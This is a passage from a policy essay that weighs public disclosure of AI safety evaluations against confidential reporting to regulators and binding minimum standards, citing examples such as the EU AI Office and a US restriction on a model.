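
### Which should come first?

Supporters of public disclosure can argue that it is useful even before anyone knows what the standards should be. Publishing costs little, and thousands of readers can notice things that a regulator would miss, as outside researchers did with the racial gap in OpenAI's system for detecting child abuse images. It also lets people in other countries see the risks and lets citizens judge regulators as well as companies. If governments wait until they can write good standards, developers may release several generations of models in the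 meantime. On this view, the right response to selective reports is to require better ones. The argument's weakness is that readers may have no power over the developer, especially when the likely victims are not its customers.

A confidential report to a regulator avoids that problem if the regulator can demand changes. The report can include the exact method of an attack, and a developer may be more candid if rivals, criminals and journalists will not read it. The regulator can also act before a release. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a private finding, Anthropic had a new safeguard within three weeks, much faster than any known response to a public leaderboard. But that case shows the danger of secrecy, since outsiders could not see the government's reasons.

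The European Union's AI Office comes closest to this arrangement. Martino Lena thinks that, besides its present powers, the Office needs a public list of the points at which developers make judgment calls, such as how to count refusals. Developers would have to state what they chose at each point and the principles behind it. The Office could then spot a company that kept making unusual choices. It wouldn't have to set a fixed standard, which Lena considers overly optimistic when the technology moves so fast.

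One argument for binding standards is that customers have little reason to pay to protect people who never chose to use the model. If the same minimum applied to every developer, the careful ones would lose less business by being careful. It would also improve the safeguards on the least protected model, which an attacker is likely to choose. The best evidence on disclosure offers some support for binding standards, because the disclosures were about breaches of existing rules. The water suppliers that improved were reporting violations of federal standards, and OSHA's press releases described violations of workplace law.

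Binding standards could still do harm if legislators set them badly. A strict limit on dangerous biology answers might block useful research, while a weak one could let a developer claim its model was officially safe. American rules would also do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. Supporters can reply that a regulator could start with precautions the leading developers already use, as FAR.AI proposed, and revise the standard as evidence comes in. Outsiders could still use published results to check whether the regulator enforced the rules.
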